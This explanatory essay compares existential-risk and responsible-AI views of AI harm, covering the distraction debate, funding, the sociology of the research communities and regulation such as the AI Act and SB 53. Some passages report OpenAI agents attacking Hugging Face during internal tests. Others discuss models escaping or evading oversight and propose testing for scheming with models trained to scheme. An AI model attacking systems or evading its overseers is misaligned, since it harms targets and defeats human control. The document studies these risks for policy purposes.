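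Existential-risk researchers can accept this way of comparing claims and reply with their own probabilities. If AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone and a policy removes a fifth of that risk, each person's chance of being killed falls by one percentage point. That gives everyone, including Russell, a serious claim. These researchers can add Critch's point that it is unfair to put people at risk without giving them a say. DAIR agrees with the pause letter that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions, but it doesn't think academics with ties to the industry should make them either.

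The justice side's best reply is that people can always imagine a bigger disaster, so known victims will never get help if they have to wait until every such risk is small. The remedy for these victims is also much better understood. Michigan could stop using its software and compensate the people it accused, whereas nobody knows which policy would reduce the risk of extinction by a fifth.

The fact that present harms have known victims is a good reason to guarantee those victims some redress, but not to spend nothing on prevention. Governments build flood defences while patients wait for operations, and few people think this wrongs the patients. The right priority also depends on who is deciding. A hospital whose software discriminates has to correct it however likely extinction is, while a foundation that has harmed nobody is freer to look for the largest expected benefit. The choice is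 hardest for a regulator that has ten inspectors and duties both to present victims and to the people prevention would protect.

Some work may reduce both present harm and the risk of extinction. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that present harms can make other existential risks worse. For example, if recommendation software spreads false claims about vaccines, a country may respond badly to a severe pandemic. They propose mechanisms of this kind without estimating how likely they are. The argument also gives priority only to harms that contribute to a larger disaster, which Russell's bankruptcy probably didn't.

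### The distraction argument

Many critics make a different complaint, that talk of extinction takes attention, money or regulation away from harms already occurring. It matters less to someone who thinks the risk of extinction is high, but whether it is true is a question about cause and effect. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from newspapers, blogs and a *Nature* editorial of 2023:

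1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment in AI;
   - technology executives dominate the policy debate and argue for regulating themselves;
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
   - politicians concentrate on laws for future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. Therefore it distracts from the harm AI does today.

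They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so each of their reasons needs checking. Critics also don't need to show all four effects. If politicians neglect discrimination because they are preoccupied with extinction, that supports the critics' argument even if investors aren't excited.

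Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm, which is plausible because ChatGPT came out months before either letter.

Executives are prominent in this debate too, but they were also prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the danger. They evidently don't need to talk about extinction to get a minister's attention. Such talk could still help them, for instance by making it easier to propose rules that apply only to systems nobody has built.

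Evidence on how companies steer discussion is limited. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Google switched off a feature of its Gemini model in February 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate images. This shows that a company will respond to an embarrassing fault in a current product, but it is poor evidence of what the company discusses with legislators.

Their evidence on politicians comes from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risk, and from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) draw the opposite conclusion. They note that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning to the European Parliament in September 2023, and that the Center helped draft the Californian bill.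 These examples show that people in power were listening, but Bareis and colleagues do not identify a measure against present harm that failed as a result, and the bill they cite was itself vetoed. President Trump's revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 removed its provisions on both bias and catastrophic risk, so excessive worry about extinction is unlikely to explain it.

The second premise assumes that attention is fixed, so that more attention to one topic means less for another. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms grew or held steady after existential risk became prominent in 2023, and that foundations kept funding organisations working on those harms. The Ford Foundation, for example, made new grants to DAIR and to Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League in August 2023.

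This is evidence against a collapse of interest, but not against a smaller loss. ChatGPT made people more curious about almost everything to do with AI, so searches about bias might have risen further without the letters. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so the August grants may reflect earlier priorities. Swoboda and colleagues accept there may be some distraction. Removing prejudice from training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent a loss of control, so a developer with one spare team has to choose which problem to work on.

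### Three experiments on public concern

The best test of whether extinction stories change individuals' concerns is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). It consisted of three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

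Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group on AI's catastrophic risks, one on its immediate harms and one on its benefits. The fourth read none. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

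The table gives the effects of the catastrophic headlines. "Unclear" means the result was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of hypotheses they tested.

| Rating | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 (unclear) |
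| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | Not reported | +0.36 (unclear) | +0.07 (unclear) |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1–10) | Not reported | −0.42 (just short of significance) | +0.11 (unclear) |

Only the −0.42 result supports the distraction argument, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Participants in that study also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which would be surprising if they were picturing human extinction.

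The headlines were a fairly weak treatment. When the third study used a ten-point scale instead of a five-point one to measure how capable people thought AI was of causing existential harm, even that increase was unclear. If five headlines barely change people's views about extinction, they probably won't change their views about much else, but years of news coverage might.

Participants in the experiment could also give every risk a high rating, whereas a newspaper has limited space on its front page. If an editor prints a story about extinction instead of one about biased hiring software, readers never see the second story. The experiment could not detect that loss, because everyone in a group read the headlines assigned to them. Hoes and Gilardi also collected some rankings, which are closer to a real choice, but they based their conclusion on the separate ratings.

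*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats the experiments as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". At most, they show this for the opinions of people who have just read some headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, more carefully treats them as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

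Campaigners may have reason to talk about present harms in any case. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that messages about extinction have not produced a lasting public movement, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Several of the team work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigns, so they have practical experience of the problem and an interest in the answer. If they are right, warnings of extinction influence the public less than critics fear, though ministers and funders could still be more receptive.

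### Summits, institutes and research

Public concern does not show how research money or legislators' time is divided. Critics have better evidence in the first international AI safety summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four discussions of risk covered subjects connected with existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The government told the UK Parliament that participating countries had agreed to develop state-led testing and safety research. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally deal with global dangers, as climate summits deal with warming more than with local air pollution. That explains some of the imbalance, but present harms can also be international, since companies sell the same hiring and face recognition software in dozens of countries.

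Britain used the summit to launch its AI Safety Institute. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

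Ten days later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, explained the change to the chair of the parliamentary committee that oversees his department. Kyle (2025) wrote that the department was dealing with bias in other ways, such as a grant scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He also warned that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The institute's remit therefore no longer included bias, but it still included something close to loss of control.

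This looks like the displacement that critics predicted, but concern about extinction is a doubtful explanation for it. The government justified the change by national security, crime and economic growth. Fortune (2025) reported it alongside calls that same week for governments to be less cautious about AI. The institute also gained a new team to study fraud and child abuse images, which are harms that AI already causes. The government had therefore shifted attention from some present harms to others that fitted its interest in crime. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). Other experts described a move from "safety" towards "national security".

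How much the institute gave up is also uncertain. Kyle said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If so, the earlier promise to study bias may have meant little in practice. The department's Fairness Innovation Challenge was not designed to take over the institute's work. According to the UK government's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), the scheme dates from 2023 and provided just over £465,000, a small sum for a national response to discrimination by AI. The government could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing how many of the institute's staff worked on bias before February 2025 and what they did afterwards.

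Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, describes a review she did with Gyevnár of 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce a risk. She still thinks that a focus on extinction does damage when it crowds out other research or makes legislators suspect that the concerns are science fiction. The review can't show whether this has happened since the letters of spring 2023, because it only covered papers published up to the beginning of that November, and work on most of them would have started before the spring.

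### What data would settle it

To find out whether funders have shifted their budgets, researchers would need records of grants by topic for several years before and after the spring of 2023. Each topic's share of funding could mislead them. Suppose a ministry raises its spending on discrimination from £10 million to £12 million, and its spending on loss of control from £1 million to £20 million. Discrimination falls from 91% of the total to 38%, yet the people studying it have more money than before. They are worse off only if the ministry would otherwise have given them more than £12 million. Researchers could estimate what it would have given by comparing it with ministries in similar countries that paid little attention to the letters.

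Researchers could test the distraction argument in legislatures by counting bills, hearings and witnesses. The critics would have a much stronger case if hearings on hiring software became rarer in the legislatures that took up extinction, but not in the others. Minutes showing that a committee dropped hiring software to make room for extinction would be stronger evidence still. The argument would be much weaker if both kinds of hearing increased and laws against present harms passed at least as often as before.

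Researchers could also repeat Hoes and Gilardi's experiment with people who advise legislators, and ask them to divide twenty hearings among different AI risks instead of rating each one. Half would first read the extinction statement, and half something unrelated to AI. Because the total is fixed, any extra hearing on extinction would have to come from another subject, and the researchers could see whether it came from discrimination or from something like military AI.

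## Whose money, membership and beliefs shape each field

Grant records would show how much money each field gets, but not whether funders, employers and colleagues influence researchers' conclusions. Sociologists have raised this question mainly about existential-risk research, but it applies equally to responsible AI, where some researchers work for the companies whose products they study.

### Forums, prizes and career advice

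In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed, then at Princeton, and four colleagues began studying the people who call their work "AI safety". Their study started with the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund created by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), they argue that several overlapping groups now form one "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

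Ahmed describes the findings in *Episode 101* of Overthink, a philosophy podcast. Recruits came mostly from computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics and philosophy, and tended to read the same few books. They posted research on forums without peer review and quickly built on each other's work. The Future Fund also paid for some computer science professors to take a semester off teaching. Ahmed says in Hendrix's podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that the professors treated the money as an ordinary grant and did not look into the ideas behind it.

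Ahmed's study is evidence that a well-connected community exists and that money helped it grow. Ahmed also infers that its members crowd out other voices and that policymakers are giving in to "manufactured urgency". The study can't establish this, because it deliberately describes only one community. Responsible AI researchers also have favourite books, conferences and foundations, so we would need to compare the two groups to show that existential-risk researchers are unusually closed to outsiders.

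Ahmed's more specific complaint is that she and some colleagues found forum posts advising people not to mention a project's link to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do the most good. Hiding such a link is wrong even if the project's conclusions are correct, because readers need to know about it to judge the work.

Prizes are harder to interpret. The Future Fund offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed its basic assumptions about AI, according to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, but FTX's bankruptcy made payment very unlikely. Open Philanthropy (2023), now called Coefficient Giving, then planned to divide $225,000 among six winners of its own contest. The contest received 135 entries, according to Schukraft (2023) in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Open Philanthropy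 separately awarded $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute as part of an effort to encourage challenges to its worldview.

A funder that wanted only agreement would be unlikely to hold this contest. But entrants had to write about when extremely powerful AI would arrive or how likely it was to cause a catastrophe, so someone who thought the money should go to people falsely accused of benefit fraud could not submit that argument. The contest could therefore improve the funder's answers to those two questions without leading it to consider others.

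Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that AI safety researchers escaped some of academia's faults by building their own institutions, but may also have lost some of its strengths, probably including review by people who don't share a writer's assumptions.

### How much money, and what it buys

Open Philanthropy has given $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, according to Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. That figure comes from a 2023 overview, so it is well out of date. In Hendrix's podcast, the researcher Jacob Metcalf says that effective altruist and longtermist groups spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress. Ahmed mentions a pool of about $20 million for safety research at the US National Science Foundation. Metcalf and Ahmed gave their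 figures in passing during interviews, and the three amounts may overlap.

A fair comparison would need a similar total for responsible AI, which is difficult to calculate because much of the work is part of ordinary jobs at universities and companies. In *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas report that existential-risk researchers sometimes deny having more resources than the responsible AI camp.

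Müller and Spielkamp also describe how money can lead to political access. In 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Müller and Spielkamp call this a channel of direct influence. The placement is good evidence of access, but to show influence they would need to identify a decision that Heinrich would have made differently without Katz.

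### The argument from ancestry

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres (2024) trace the community's ideas further back than Ahmed and her colleagues do. They coined "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings, and several of the other movements look forward to superhuman intelligence or settling space.

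*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's argument that twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to improve humanity through selective breeding, developed transhumanism, and that the other TESCREAL movements are closely connected to it. In their account, many people belong to several of these movements, and wealthy supporters, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, have together contributed tens of billions of dollars. Gebru and Torres conclude that the movements drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost any mental task, and that eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain common among them.

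They support the history with leading figures' writings, investigative reporting on financial links, and scholarship on eugenics. The causal claim is less secure. Torres says in Hendrix's podcast that profit explains half or less of why the leading AI companies exist, and that without these ideologies people almost certainly would not be talking about AGI. Such ideas plausibly inspired DeepMind's founders, who Torres says had a long history in these circles. But Google bought the company in 2014 hoping to make money, and nobody can observe what its engineers would have built without these ideologies. Torres also accepts that many people at AI companies reject them or have never noticed the connection.

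DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* claims that these inherited attitudes result in systems that harm marginalised groups. Yet such harm can occur without them. The hospital software that predicted costs disadvantaged Black patients because its developers relied on convenient billing records, which required no belief in transhumanism. To show that intellectual ancestry makes a difference, Gebru and Torres would have to find worse or more frequent harms in systems from companies with these roots than in similar systems from other companies.

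Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay it are responsible for deaths AI could prevent. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who both believe in liberal democracy. The shared label may help an outsider understand their debate, but it doesn't predict what either side wants. Bareis and colleagues run into this problem when they say Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped bring the existential-risk agenda into the centre of American policy. Andreessen's opposition to delaying AI makes him an unlikely advocate for that agenda.

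Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because anyone who thinks AI might drive humanity extinct within 30 years will worry about it, whatever their philosophy. That is mostly right, unless the probability is so small that the decision depends on whether future people count. Torres also points out that some longtermists include "posthuman" descendants in "humanity", so *Homo sapiens* could disappear without what they call human extinction. Readers can check this in the longtermists' own writings, and it would surprise many people who want to prevent extinction.

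One of Gebru and Torres's arguments is that nobody can design proper tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. This argument doesn't depend on the history of transhumanism, and Heidy Khlaaf reached a very similar conclusion from safety engineering.

### The same questions about responsible AI

Technology companies employ some of the people who study responsible AI, including most of Deng and colleagues, who reviewed industry practice. According to Bristow and colleagues, responsible AI researchers complain that companies have fired people for raising concerns about harm, and that these are often companies that now invest heavily in alignment. Bristow and colleagues do not count cases. If such firings happen regularly, published company research will make products look safer than they are, even if every paper is honest, because the people with the worst findings will have left.

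Foundations could create the opposite bias, since a researcher with a grant to study discrimination may find it harder to get another if she reports finding none. Companies also fund existential-risk research. OpenAI, for example, has offered grants for work on controlling superhuman AI. Bristow and colleagues add that talk of extinction can help companies recruit staff because it makes the work sound important.

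Responsible AI has its own gatekeepers. Metcalf and the sociologist Jenna Burrell edited the special issue of the journal *First Monday* that included the papers by Ahmed's team and by Gebru and Torres. Both say in Hendrix's podcast that critical work about power had been hard to publish. Earlier reviewers had called some of the papers too negative about a community or too quick to generalise about people, which Metcalf took to mean "don't name power".

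Those reviewers may have been protecting their own field, or their objection to generalising about people may have been fair, since Brennan raises it too. The editors responded by having contributors review each other's papers, so researchers who had criticised one community for relying on sympathetic colleagues did something similar themselves. This is no reason to dismiss their findings, but the work of both communities warrants the same caution.

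### Which researchers worry about what

O'Donovan and colleagues tested whether AI researchers' concerns vary with who they are and where they work. They used University College London's 2024 survey, in which about 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main worry. The team invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020 and analysed 4,260 responses, 81% of them from men and 77% from people working at universities or research organisations.

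These were the main differences in what people said worried them most:

| Worry | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Women: 8% | Men: 4% |
| Existential risk or alignment | Think AGI is inevitable: 5% | Do not: 1% |
| Hype | Think AGI is inevitable: 2% | Do not: 10% |
| Privacy | Think AGI is inevitable: 5% | Do not: 2% |
| Hype | Work in firms: 7% | Work elsewhere: 4% |
| Jobs | Work in firms: 9% | Work elsewhere: 7% |
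| Environment | Work in firms: 0% | Work at universities or research organisations: 2% |

Comparing 51 topics across five pairs of groups would take 255 tests, and about 13 would pass the paper's 5% threshold by chance. The small gap on jobs could be one of these. The gaps on privacy and the environment, which have reported p-values of 0.00002, are much less likely to be due to chance.

Someone who doubts that AGI will ever exist has little reason to fear it, so the gap on existential risk doesn't show that either group is biased. Women may worry more about bias because they have experienced it, or because more of them study it, but 92% of women named something other than bias. The comparison did not adjust for research topic.

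Employers seem to affect researchers' views less than a simple theory of corporate influence would predict. Company researchers hardly mentioned the environment, which might reflect their employers' interest in building data centres. But they were about as concerned as other researchers about AI's effects on different social groups, and 43% of them thought companies should need the creator's explicit permission to use work as training data, compared with 47% of academics.

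O'Donovan and colleagues also draw on a finding from the sociology of technology that people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step away, such as managers who rely on it but did not build it. They say their results support this, but they compared researchers only with the general public. A proper test would also need people one step away, such as AI investors and executives.

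The two camps' concerns overlap. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts chose their top three concerns from 24 risks. If they had chosen at random, 12.5% would have picked each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts. Power centralisation, a frequent concern of sociologists, was chosen by 23.5%, and dangerous capabilities, which existential-risk researchers often study, by 21.6%.

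### From origin to error

A belief's origin can't make it false, but it can affect how much weight to give someone's word. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. A researcher then publishes a warning. If she had a 90% chance of doing so if the model was dangerous and a 30% chance if it was safe, the new odds are:

1/9 × 0.9/0.3 = 1/3

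Suppose a researcher's warning raises a reader's probability that a danger is real from 10% to 25%. He then learns that her funder renews grants only for people who publish warnings, so she had a 90% chance of publishing one whether or not the danger was real. The likelihood ratio is now 0.9/0.9, or 1, so he should return to 10%. He shouldn't drop to zero, because a warning she would have published anyway is no evidence of safety. Likewise, he shouldn't change his estimate of a product's fairness because of a report from a company employee who always says the product is fair.

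A researcher's funding and affiliations matter most when outsiders have to take the researcher's word. Carlsmith's job at Open Philanthropy, for example, is a good reason to be cautious about his probability estimates. Where he gives an argument for a premise, readers can examine it, so his employer matters much less.

Selective recruitment can also make agreement within a field look more significant than it is. If 1,000 students hear the case for existential risk and only the 50 it convinces join the field, a later survey of the field will show near-unanimity, though 95% of the students were unconvinced. Responsible AI is subject to the same effect, since people who consider algorithmic discrimination trivial rarely spend their careers on it.

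Selection also affects which questions researchers ask. Müller and Spielkamp suspect that longtermists neglect slow routes to catastrophe, such as human rights violations that weaken democracies until countries can't cooperate in an emergency. They admit that showing this would take empirical research.

Critics can avoid the problem of origins by examining the arguments directly. Bareis and colleagues did this with 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found bold claims with little support, and many papers that tied loss of control to machines becoming conscious or self-aware. One paper predicted that AI would develop motives once it knew about its "own mortality". This is a serious criticism of those papers, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't require a conscious machine. The review also left out the blogs and books that, by its own account, dominate the debate.

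### Standpoint theory

O'Donovan and colleagues drew partly on Sandra Harding, a philosopher associated with standpoint theory, in expecting marginalised researchers to have different priorities. In its careful form, the theory holds that people's social position affects what they notice, and that those with little power often see failures that people in charge can ignore. The families in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal knew that the accusations against them were false, and learned how hard it was to contest them. Officials could work for years without discovering either fact. Researchers who start with the families will therefore ask better questions.

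In this form, the theory allows that people with less power can be wrong and disagree with each other. A family accused of fraud can know that it did not commit it, but would need the authorities' records to find out how many other accusations were false.

A common objection to standpoint theory is that people can use it to dismiss any criticism of their claims as a product of the critic's privilege. Bristow and colleagues quote the view that elites focus on extinction because they are "unlikely to experience harm from ‘AI’ unless everyone else on the planet does first". That may explain why some rich people think about extinction, but it isn't evidence about whether AI could cause it.

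In Hendrix's podcast, Ahmed recalls Gebru saying in a lecture that some of the poorly paid workers who label data for AI companies believe the industry's promises without realising that they may not share the benefits. These workers may well be mistaken. But if researchers trust workers who complain and call hopeful ones misled, they are using their own opinions to decide whose experience counts. A careful standpoint theorist would ask what the hopeful workers had noticed, then check both the hopeful and the complaining workers' claims against wages and working conditions.

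### What would show bias

Different concerns are not enough to show bias, because people can reasonably specialise. Results that vary with the funder when researchers use the same methods would be better evidence. Suppose vendors and foundations each pay for 20 audits of hiring software, and 16 of the vendors' audits find no discrimination, compared with 8 of the foundations'. The vendors may have influenced the auditors, or they may have volunteered only their best products. Both groups of auditors could test the same products by the same procedure, and register each audit in advance so that nobody could hide the result. If the gap remained, differences between the products could not explain it.

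Existential-risk researchers could run a similar test on evidence of scheming. People from both fields would read the same transcripts of a model's behaviour, without knowing who had run the experiment, and judge whether the model was scheming. Some transcripts would come from models deliberately trained to scheme, so the judgements could be checked. If existential-risk researchers kept seeing scheming in ordinary models, or responsible AI researchers kept missing it in models trained to scheme, that would be evidence of bias as well as disagreement.

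## What to regulate, and by what means

Legislators have to write rules for AI before researchers have run tests like these. People who think harm comes mainly from how organisations use AI usually want laws about particular uses, such as hiring or policing. Those more worried about what the most capable models can do want laws that apply to those models however customers use them. The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds of rule, while California's SB 53 covers only models.

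### Rules for uses and rules for models

The AI Act lists "high-risk" uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and several kinds of police work. The Act's duties for these uses don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices, which have their own safety rules. Older laws apply in the meantime. An employer who discriminates breaks equality law whether or not they use software to do it, and medical regulators can keep an unreliable diagnostic tool off the market.

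The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They are strictest for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers of these models must test them, reduce any systemic risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in effect since 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework each year explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, as AESOP Academy (2026) reports. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion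 in damage, in a single incident. Illinois's SB 315 also targets developers of the most capable models.

Developers can estimate training compute from the number of parameters, N, which are the adjustable numbers in a model, and the number of tokens, D, which are the words or pieces of words in its training text:

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The EU's systemic-risk rules would cover this model, but SB 53 would not unless the developer used more than 83 trillion tokens. A compute threshold is convenient because a company can tell before training whether it will cross it. But the threshold is a rough guide to danger, because better methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, and a model can often do more if its user lets it reason for longer, which adds nothing to the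 training total.

### A hiring tool under both kinds of law

Suppose a software firm builds a tool that ranks CVs, using a frontier model from a large AI developer, and sells it to a supermarket chain that hires in Europe and California. These are the main duties:

| Company | What it must do | Under which law |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Test the model for systemic risks, report serious incidents, and give the software firm documentation of what the model can and can't do | AI Act, model rules (in force) |
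| AI developer | Publish a framework for catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents | SB 53 (in force) |
| Software firm | Manage the tool's risks, check its data, keep technical records, and make human oversight possible | AI Act, high-risk rules (from December 2027) |
| Supermarket chain | Follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep logs, and tell applicants about the tool | AI Act, high-risk rules (from December 2027) |
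| Supermarket chain | Avoid discriminating between applicants | Equality law (in force) |

Suppose the tool marks people down for career gaps, which excludes more women than men. The AI developer could obey every rule for models without noticing this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU's systemic-risk rules, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Unfair rejections would not count as a catastrophe under SB 53, however many there were. If forty software firms used the same model, each would have to discover the problem for itself.

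Rules for uses have the opposite gap, since they can miss risks that arise before a model is put to use. The software firm can test how its tool ranks applicants, but it can't see what happened while the developer was training the model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests, when there was no customer or product use for a regulator to assess. OpenAI's framework does cover some internal models, where the risk is that they could get around oversight.

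A recruiter could also skip the software firm and paste CVs into an ordinary chatbot. Under the AI Act, an organisation that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose may take on the duties of a company that sells tools for that purpose, and many recruiters won't know this.

American law already gives rejected job applicants some ways to complain. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a rejected applicant to sue Workday, which makes hiring software, on the theory that the company had acted as an agent of the employers who used its software. New York City has required yearly independent bias audits of hiring software since 2023. These audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups, so a program that picked applicants at random could do well. Raji and colleagues found the same weakness in audits based on the 80% rule.

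### Company capability thresholds

Because compute is a rough guide, AI companies also measure abilities directly. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could create new ways of causing such harm, and needs safeguards during development as well. OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. In August 2026, OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to its Astra models because they might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It also paused many projects until they met those rules.

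The choice of criteria determines which harms trigger the thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives priority to a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Discrimination in hiring fails the "net new" criterion almost by definition, since employers discriminated long before they had AI. OpenAI says it deals with lesser harms by other means.

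METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares company policies and finds that they set conditions for halting development if safeguards are inadequate. SB 53 gives such policies some legal force by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but the developers still choose the thresholds. OpenAI (2026) says some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires, so it could presumably drop those without breaking the law.

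### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that AI companies have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering but left out the decision about how much risk the public will tolerate. Somebody has to make that decision before engineers can show that a system is safe enough. They take this from the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he considered similar to the everyday risks people accept. He thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate the risk and leave the decision about it to others.

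Engineers can use a tolerable level of risk to work out how reliable a safety device must be. Suppose a chemical plant without an automatic shut-off valve would have a fatal leak every 10 years, and the regulator tolerates one every 50,000 years. The valve has to reduce the risk by a factor of 5,000, so it may fail in no more than 0.02% of emergencies. Engineers call this safety integrity level 3, on a scale of four, and the safety case has to show that the valve achieves it.

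Khlaaf and Myers West find no numerical safety target in AI companies' frameworks. One company proposed to argue that its models would not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the term or saying how unlikely such a catastrophe had to be. Google DeepMind's framework used a safety case to help set a safety target, although a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets an existing target. Khlaaf and Myers West worry most about military buyers, who may see the term "safety case" and assume that a model meets the standards for other defence systems.

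They are right that the companies judge their own risk. OpenAI's definition of severe harm specifies how many casualties count, but not what probability of them would be acceptable, such as 1% or one in a million. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, the bodies that review these judgements at OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the companies' own councils, advisory groups and board committees.

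However, a regulator that set a number would have trouble checking whether an AI system met it. Engineers can test a valve by opening and closing it thousands of times, but they can't stage thousands of realistic attempts by an AI system to escape human control. In April 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West set aside fears about AI autonomy as speculative, which became harder to do after the break-in at Hugging Face. A government could still set the level and refuse permission to any developer who couldn't show that a model met it, though for the most capable models that might amount to a ban.

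### The developers' answer

Developers mostly reply that they are working towards proper safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or release. Anthropic published what it called sketches of such arguments, and said that ideally a safety case would conclude with a limit on the probability of catastrophe. That limit would be the figure Khlaaf and Myers West want, though somebody would still have to decide whether it was low enough.

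OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, goes further in one respect, proposing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

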